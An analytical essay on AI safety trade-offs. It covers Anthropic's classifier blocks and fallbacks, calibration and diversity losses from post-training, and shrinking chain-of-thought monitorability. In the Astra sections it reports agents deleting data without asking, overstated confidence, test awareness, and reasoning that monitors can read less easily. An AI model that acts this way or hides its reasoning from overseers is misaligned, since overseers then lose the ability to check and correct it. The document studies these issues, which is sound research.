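Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups looking for help with risky biological research and because the new model could do real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It outperformed specialized protein models without having been trained for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

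So the company diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Fallback also makes a false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. That lowers F in the formula above, which justifies a stricter threshold, although more of users' requests are then diverted.

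Anthropic made the block broad on purpose. It later explained that it knew the false positives would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists got a less useful model so that everyone else could have it sooner. That is a reasonable choice if the block is temporary, and it means the launch figures reflect a deadline as well as the limits of the technology.

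Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't really comparable with January's 0.05%, which covered only refusals of harmless requests, because it counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and includes blocks that Anthropic intended. The average is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience. If 3% of sessions concern biology and the classifier diverts all of them, biology adds only 3 percentage points to the average, but biologists lose the model completely. Outside testers who gave Fable 5 science and security tasks found rates far higher than 5%.

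Anthropic suspended access to the model soon after launch and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls.

Around the same time, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to tell apart:

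| Category | Example | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defenses by breaking in | Blocked until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Often allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw, reading security logs | Meant to be allowed, but sometimes blocked |

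The blocks in the last two rows come from the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5 is more dangerous than those models, so its threshold is stricter, as the formula predicts.

### August: most biology fallbacks disappear

The August update, released two months after launch, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised constitution. People could then use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and health professionals got more help with clinical work.

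If Anthropic kept its blocks on dual-use research and the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks must have involved requests it did not want to block. The launch classifier was evidently very crude, which made a large improvement fairly easy. The remaining 15% of fallbacks are a mixture of harmful requests, dual-use research and false positives, so the next round is unlikely to cut fallbacks by another 85%.

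Anthropic says the new classifier became better at spotting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests, and the rewritten rules and new training data make that likely. The company also says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. But the classifier blocks much less than before, and Anthropic gave no rate of missed harm before or after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a little more harm gets through.

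The meaning of the 85% figure also changed within a few weeks. In August it was the drop in biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. Anthropic's September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, gives it as the drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These measures cover different sets of requests. An 85% drop in fallbacks across a product could come mostly from elementary questions, in which case a molecular biologist might hardly notice it.

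By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were still blocked probably got better answers.

### September: better judgment or looser rules?

On September 1, Anthropic announced that the new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives. It also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in software but not to write programs that exploit them.

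A policy change of this kind lowers the number of interventions without reducing errors. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 40 of them on searches for vulnerabilities that Anthropic wanted to block at the time. If Anthropic now permits those searches, and better training removes another 20 interventions, the total falls by 60%, but only the drop of 20 comes from a better classifier. We don't know how much of the actual reduction came from the policy change and how much from better training.

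Permitting these searches may still have been right. Anthropic distinguishes searching source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain it, from searching compiled programs, which is more often done by attackers who don't have the source. Fable 5.1 permits source code searches for everyone and blocks searches of compiled programs. On Fable 5, Anthropic had aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, so the new rule gives defenders an ability they didn't have before. Because this gain in usefulness comes from a judgment about who benefits more from the ability, it could be reversed as quickly as it was made.

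Two tests give a better idea of whether the classifier itself improved. In one, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. Anthropic had classed this work as benign under the old rules too, so relabeling alone doesn't explain the drop. The looser policy may still have helped indirectly, because fixing a flaw looks a lot like searching for one, and once searching is allowed, the classifier no longer needs a safety margin around it.

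The other test measured what share of harmful examples the classifiers flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale, which rules out a large loss of safety on those examples, though a saturated test can't rule out a small one. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards came to block less legitimate work without a matching loss of safety. Anthropic chose to keep a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so its safeguards still blocked more defensive programming than those on the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

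### One model, two sets of safeguards

Most estimates of how much safety measures reduce capability compare models that differ in several ways. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate. Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users, has looser safeguards.

Anthropic tested both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks in subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and engineering design. Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% and Fable 5.1 solved 55.8%. Fable's extra safeguards therefore lowered the score on this test by 5.1 percentage points, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the model could otherwise have solved.

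Each version attempted every task at least ten times. The standard error of each score is between 1.6 and 2 points, so the difference between the scores is about twice its own standard error. The classifiers probably do lower the score, but the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points. The result also applies only to a benchmark with many scientific tasks, and someone who uses Fable to write advertising copy would probably see no drop.

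The previous generation scored 45% as Mythos 5 and 42% as Fable 5, a difference of 3 points. So the measured cost went up, if anything, in the release that was supposed to reduce false positives. With errors this large, the increase may be chance. But there is a reason to expect something like it:

lost score = share of tasks diverted × (main model's score on those tasks − fallback model's score on them)

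Suppose a classifier diverts 10% of tasks to a fallback model that solves 30% of them, and the main model would have solved 60%. The overall success rate falls by 3 percentage points. If a new main model could solve 80% of the diverted tasks and the fallback model stays the same, the loss grows to 5 points, even though the classifier diverts tasks as often as before. A developer has to keep improving the classifier or the fallback model to keep the loss from growing.

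The classifiers have their largest effect in cybersecurity. They triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that answered in its place. This is the intended result, and it means that only vetted users benefit from advances in these skills.

The same safety classifier also appears to lower performance more when a benchmark scores blocked tasks as zero than when another model completes them. Anthropic notes that blocked tasks counted as zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while on most other benchmarks an Opus model completed them.

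Fallback can also make a system slightly less safe. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of each deployed system, looking for behavior such as deception or help with misuse. With fallback on, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several measures because the conversation passed to an older, less well-aligned model. Anthropic points out that the older model is also less able to help with anything dangerous, and that at such low scores the measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help. The safeguard therefore trades a small regression in alignment for keeping the stronger model away from a weapons project, which is probably worth accepting.

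### Asking who the user is

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. False positives have decreased, but the dual-use block is still in place after two new versions of the model.

The argument for keeping the classifiers depends partly on whether anyone tries to misuse these models. According to a report from the radio station WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts at cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. It described these as the most notable cases, not as typical misuse. They show that the misuse represented by M in the formula is real, but not how many attempts there are for each researcher turned away.

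Vetting users eases the dual-use problem because it adds information that isn't in the request. Suppose one in 10,000 people who send a certain request means harm, and that checking identities and employers reduces this to one in a million among vetted users. The same request from a vetted user is then a hundred times less likely to be harmful, so even without a better classifier, a developer can justify answering it for vetted users while blocking it for everyone else.

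Anthropic has two such programs. By September, its Life Sciences Verification Program, run with the US government, had enrolled its first participants, who could use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development. Its Cyber Verification Program offered Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon. By the release of version 5.2, Anthropic had expanded both programs and was taking applications for Mythos from organizations in either field.

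Access programs expanded more slowly than the classifiers improved. At launch in June, Anthropic had expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks, but in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organizations. Retraining a classifier helps every user at once, whereas each applicant to an access program has to be checked. Researchers who couldn't qualify were about as limited at the end of 2026 as they had been in June.

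A developer can also offer the capability in a restricted form. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for people to review. Every enterprise customer can use it without getting general access to the model. This recovers some of the defensive value of Mythos, but only for tasks that the developer has anticipated and built a product for.

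Better detection may still reduce the blocking that comes from uncertainty. Self-assessment, a misuse detector introduced in October 2026, becomes more accurate as the model becomes more capable. If that continues, the progress that makes missed misuse more harmful would also make misuse easier to detect, and thresholds might not have to tighten with each new model. The detector would help least with requests whose wording gives no clue to their purpose, which are the ones Fable 5.2 still diverts.

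## Costs that persisted or grew: calibration, variety and readable reasoning

Users notice when a classifier blocks a request, but post-training can also do damage that barely shows in a model's average test scores. The model may become overconfident or give everyone much the same answer, and making models larger hasn't reliably fixed either problem. The newest models are also getting harder to oversee, though only partly because of safety measures.

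### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, giving its chosen answer a probability of 60% on 50 of them and 90% on the other 50. If it gets 30 of the first group and 45 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose further training makes it 95% confident in every answer, but it still gets 75 right. Its confidence is now 20 points too high, and a user can no longer tell from it which answers are more likely to be right.

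The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.20.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration in this way after post-training, even though its exam average barely changed. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found the same in seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each base model with the chat version its developer had released, using MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU with ten options per question. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, never by more than 3 points. Calibration error rose in all seven, from a range of 0.02–0.07 to a range of 0.33–0.66.

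The error did not consistently fall as models got larger. Among the tuned Gemma-3 models, it fell from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, but among the Qwen2.5 models it rose from 0.33 at 1.5 billion to 0.45 at 7 billion.

### A repair that undid the safety training

Hu and colleagues then blended each tuned model's weights with its base model's, much as Lin and colleagues had done to recover lost test scores. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces toxic text, and higher is safer.

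| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| Blend, 40% tuned | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| Blend, 90% tuned | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| Tuned | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The 40% blend was more accurate than either parent and recovered about three fifths of the lost calibration. The best blend beat the tuned model by over 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters, but only marginally in the smallest models. With Llama-3.1-8B, a blend scored 33.0% on the science test GPQA, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. The blend's calibration error was 0.065, against 0.320 for the tuned model.

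Hu and colleagues call such blends Pareto-superior, which is true of accuracy and calibration on one test. But the last two columns of the table show that the 40% blend follows instructions about half as well as the tuned model and scores at the base model's level on safety. Even the 90% blend lost about two thirds of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues reply that anyone can already download the base model, so a blend adds no new risk. If that is true, a developer who deployed the blend would still be deploying a less safe model, so this doesn't count as a case of the safety trade-off shrinking.

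Temperature scaling, a simpler repair, may be better. It divides the model's internal scores by a constant before they become probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer comes first. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labeled questions for each task, can't raise accuracy and does nothing for open-ended writing. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who only wants well-calibrated confidence figures on multiple-choice questions could get them without weakening the safety training.

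Like other comparisons with a base model, this one can't isolate the effect of safety training. The same post-training also raised Gemma-3-12B's score on hard mathematics problems from 16% to 56%.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models to see whether they still have the problem, because the companies don't release the base versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as examples of the model's common minor faults. OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged minor misbehavior of all kinds in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's, and concealed uncertainty was among the categories that became less common. So overconfidence persists in at least one current flagship, though it is probably declining. These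 flags concern what a model tells its user, so they aren't comparable with the calibration errors above, which come from the probabilities it gives to answers.

### How small preferences crowd out other answers

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, review earlier work which found that RLHF significantly reduces the variety of a model's output. The reason lies in what RLHF optimizes. InstructGPT's training formula, without the term for pretraining text, has a known best solution. The ideal model gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

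π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from π₀.

Suppose the original model, when asked for a short poem, writes about the sea half the time and about a garden the other half. The reward model scores sea poems at 1.0 and garden poems at 0.9. β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. With β at InstructGPT's value of 0.02, training favors sea poems by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148 to 1, and the model writes them more than 99% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is only 2.7 to 1, and about a quarter of the poems are still about gardens. But a high β also preserves more of the behavior the developer wanted to train away.

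A slight preference among raters can therefore lead a model to give the kind of answer they prefer almost every time, even if training works perfectly. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, so there is little reason to expect larger models to avoid this. Some of the lost variety is deliberate, since a model that has stopped writing insults produces a narrower range of text, but losing variety among answers that nobody objected to is a drawback.

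Blending weights helps here too. Hu and colleagues found that some blends of Gemma-3-12B gave a better combination of variety and quality on open-ended prompts than a simple compromise between the two parent models would. These blends would have the same safety problem as those in the table.

### Predicting what people do

Shapira and colleagues also measured a consequence for social science, where researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. This requires a model that predicts how people actually behave, including when they bluff or take revenge. But people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to prefer cooperative and fair ones.

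The study compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a seller who could lie described a product's quality to a buyer 20 times. The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, and measured how well those probabilities correlated with the players' choices. They repeated the comparison on two simpler sets of decisions. The table counts the model pairs in which each version predicted people better, excluding pairs whose results were too poor to be informative.

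| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games played 10 times | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

(A matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, gives each player two options and a table of payoffs.)

The last two rows show that post-training did not make the models worse at everything. When people play a game once, they stay fairly close to what game theory recommends, and so do the aligned models. Once players have a history with each other, they start to reward and punish, and the aligned models' predictions fall behind those of the base models. The same change occurs within the bargaining game. In the first round, aligned models did better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models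 led by 82 to 4.

Changing the prompt didn't close the gap. In the bargaining and negotiation games, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player.

The gap also tended to widen with model size, the opposite of what optimists about scale would predict. In bargaining, the base model's median lead in correlation was 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. Between the same size groups, the lead rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in repeated matrix games.

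The trend is only suggestive, because the size groups contain different model families and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. All the models have public weights, so the trend may not continue in much larger commercial models. A widening gap could also mean that aligned models improved with size but base models improved faster. As with calibration, the comparison covers all post-training, of which safety is one part. Still, the measured loss grew in larger models, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. Most users will never care about this loss, and researchers who do can use a base model where a developer has released one.

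### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Developers now let models work for hours as agents, and they often have a second model monitor them for problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

A reasoning model's chain of thought is some of the best evidence available of why it acted as it did. If a model does badly at a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or was holding back, but its written reasoning might. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, says this requires legibility (a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (the reasoning includes all the steps the model needed to reach its answer).

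Neither quality is guaranteed. Training rewards good results, and reasoning that helps a model achieve them may leave out things an overseer would want to know. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

### Astra: better behaved and harder to check

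In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, alignment improved but monitorability got worse. In a simulation of coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53%. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less.

To measure this, OpenAI has a monitor answer a question about what a model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, and compares the reply with the known truth. The score is, in essence,

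share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning scored lower than those that read only Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length, though it remained in a few tests. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

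The count of serious flags also came from a monitor, so if Astra is harder to read, some of the drop could reflect missed cases rather than better alignment. Missed cases probably don't explain most of the drop, since deleting someone's data is visible in the actions themselves. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, although the drop in serious flags was just as large when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

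Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. The title of a March 2026 OpenAI post sums up its finding: *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, Astra could follow instructions about the style of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This ability is harmless in itself, but it makes written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

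The trend also appears outside OpenAI's own tests. AISI has tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is that models need to write down their steps to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing down its steps Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

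### A loss of safety caused by capability

Astra's monitorability fell because the model became more capable, so the drop is not a cost of a safety measure, as over-refusal is. Subtracting one capability score from another would not reveal this drop.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes much of the problem to ordinary progress. The better a base model predicts text, the more it can later work out without writing anything down, and some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further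 evidence linking better text prediction to lower monitorability and calls for every leading lab to publish its figures.

A loss of safety leads to a trade-off when a developer gives up something to prevent it, such as a training method or computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", which means giving up an easy way to make it tidier. OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

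Written reasoning also takes computing, so developers have a reason to shorten it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly and measured the effect on oversight. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined. On GPQA, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. Leaving aside a correction for the answer's length, the reward is

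log( probability of the answer given its own reasoning / average probability of that answer over all the sampled reasonings )

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. Reasoning so vague that it could have led to any of the answers gets a reward of zero. A penalty for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code. No monitor grades the text, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

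On GPQA, this recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in text. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Scores on the two capability tests that Anwar and colleagues report held steady or improved. The remaining drawback is therefore mostly a modest amount of extra text, and better training reduced it, as optimists would expect.

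But GPT-OSS-120B had become less informative because the researchers trained it to be brief. Astra also seems to rely less on written reasoning, and nobody knows whether the same training would help it as much. If models keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, keeping monitorability at a fixed level could require larger and larger sacrifices. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Without them, keeping that promise could mean holding back a more capable model.

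## How far the record supports a forecast

Many of the safety-capability trade-offs in these cases shrank, but there are reasons to doubt both that the measured reductions were real and that the known cases resemble the trade-offs still to come. If both were true, it would be reasonable to forecast that the remaining trade-offs will shrink too.

### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A cost has shrunk only if safety held, so the record depends on safety benchmarks measuring safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely such benchmarks follow general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and put the tests on a common scale. They then looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

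capability score of a model = sum over tests of (weight of the test) × (model's standardized score)

A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
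|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

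Capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top three rows behave like ordinary capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer can raise those scores just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The bigger model also contains more knowledge about weapons, so the overall risk may have grown.

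The choice of metric can also make safety appear to improve when only capability has. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across language models because it reflects both calibration and accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer using the Brier score could report better calibration with every release even if the models stayed just as overconfident.

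However, an improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whether the cause is safety research or scale. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve on their own and advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist, a view that optimists about scale could largely share.

Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose every model scores between 70 and 72 on a safety test, in exact order of capability. The correlation is perfect, but the scores barely differ between the least and most capable models, and safety work could still raise them a lot. In the discussion of *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that the spread of scores across models matters here.

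Later work supports the main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same topic. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, scoring method was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks agreed.

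They also found that models scoring well on refusal still tended to score badly on over-refusal. The evidence that predicting answers takes two separate traits rather than one was clearer for these two kinds of test than for any other pair of topics. But a single trait, caution, could produce the same result, since it raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores, and their one-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers can improve each score independently.

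Capability gains don't always bring safety gains. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models on capability and on avoiding harm in scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

### Zero refusals and revised tests

An over-refusal test is uninformative once a model refuses nothing in it. If a model refuses none of n harmless requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Sonnet 5 refused none of Anthropic's 300 harmless requests about elections, so its true rate on such requests could be as high as about 1%. If a model refuses one harmless request in 10,000, showing that its successor refuses half as many would take nearly half a million requests to each model. The separation measure d′ also fails at a refusal rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity.

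A forecast that refusals will keep falling on such a test is therefore uninformative. Overcaution may also appear in forms the test doesn't measure. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models often hedged but partly helped with dual-use protein tasks, and a simple count of refusals would miss this. They also point out that in an automated research pipeline, a refusal at any step stops the whole job. If a model refuses 1% of steps at random, about 40% of 50-step jobs will fail, so a refusal rate that hardly bothers someone chatting could be a serious problem for someone running agents.

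Developers also revise their private tests between releases. Anthropic's 2026 test update moved Fable 5's safety score by a full point without any change to the model. A less obvious error can arise if a developer builds the new test from requests that the current model got wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of refusing each of 1,000 harmless requests, and the developer keeps the 100 or so it refuses. If the developer runs those requests again, the same model will refuse about ten of them. Refusals will appear to have fallen by 90%, even though the model is the same.

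Running both the old and new models on the new test avoids this error, and Anthropic's system cards include such comparisons. But when the test is private, only the developer can run the comparison, and outsiders can't check whether the new requests are easier or harder than the old ones.

### Solved costs are easier to find

Even if every measurement were sound, the known cases would be a biased sample. Researchers who shrink a trade-off have a method and results to publish, which those who try and fail often lack. Safety measures with excessive drawbacks never reach users, so nobody tracks whether those drawbacks shrink over time. Anthropic did publish the 44% refusal rate of its first classifier prototype, but it might not have if it had never produced a usable version.

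An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 8 of 10 recorded costs shrank, so the odds are 8 to 2, or 4. Suppose also that a cost that shrinks is three times as likely to be recorded as one that persists. Then

true odds = recorded odds / 3 = 4/3, or about 1.33

and the estimated share of costs that shrink is 1.33/2.33, or 57%, instead of 80%. The answer depends heavily on how much more likely the shrinking costs are to be recorded:

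| How many times as likely | Estimated share that shrink |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |

Ten cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval around 80% would run from about 49% to 94%. Dividing the odds by three turns that into 24% to 85%, which hardly narrows the forecast. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the same companies and methods appear in several cases.

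Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it could be below one, because alarming trade-offs also attract attention, as the one reported in *Safety Tax* did in 2025. To measure it, someone would have to list the safety measures that developers announce in a given year and follow all of them, including the ones they abandon.

Selection can also make a trade-off appear where there is none. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on several safety benchmarks. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between doing less of a harmful task and recognizing harmless activity as harmless was +0.02. Among the first seven models it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If they had published after seven models,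 the larger study would have looked like a trade-off disappearing.

### Which costs developers want to reduce

Customers notice over-refusal and complain about it. Weidener and colleagues observe that leading developers now compete openly to reduce it, advertising successive models as refusing fewer harmless requests. Given these incentives, it would be surprising if such refusals hadn't fallen.

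Other trade-offs get much less commercial attention than over-refusal. Few customers would notice that a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, or that it gives a thousand other people the same answer. Commercial pressure partly works against readable reasoning, because shorter reasoning is cheaper. So how quickly over-refusal fell is a poor guide to how quickly these trade-offs will shrink.

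Drug companies are an intermediate case. They are few but can pay a lot, which gives developers a reason to build access programs for vetted researchers. A student with the same question has less influence on developers.

Commercial pressure explains where developers put their effort, but not whether they will succeed. Developers can also reduce complaints by making a model more permissive, which is easier than improving its judgment.

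### Trends that turned around

Extrapolating from model size has gone wrong in both directions. Ian McKenzie, who organized a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, described its results at the *Workshop on the Scaling Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024). The contest collected 11 datasets on which larger models did worse. The analysis found four likely causes:

- The model repeats memorized text instead of following instructions. Told to end a proverb with an unusual word, it may finish it the usual way.
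- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
- It solves an easier task contained in the real one.
- Correct but misleading examples in the prompt throw it off.

In one sense, larger models should be more prone to all of these mistakes, since they have memorized more and pick up patterns faster. But on some tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger models, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling. A forecast based only on the decline would have been too pessimistic. Researchers also found the opposite pattern, an inverted U, in which performance improves and then gets worse.

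TruthfulQA may be a case where the trade-off between model size and truthfulness reversed. In early tests, the largest models were the least truthful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that the share of false answers from Qwen2.5 base models, before the study's corrective training, fell from 53% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12% at 72 billion. But agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96% in the same models. A single forecast about how "alignment" changes with scale would have been wrong about one of these two measures.

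A forecaster who has only a benchmark's average score may be unable to foresee a change in its trend. *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) gives an artificial example of a benchmark with two groups of questions. The average rises steadily until models have mastered one group, and then the trend changes because only scores on the other group can still improve.

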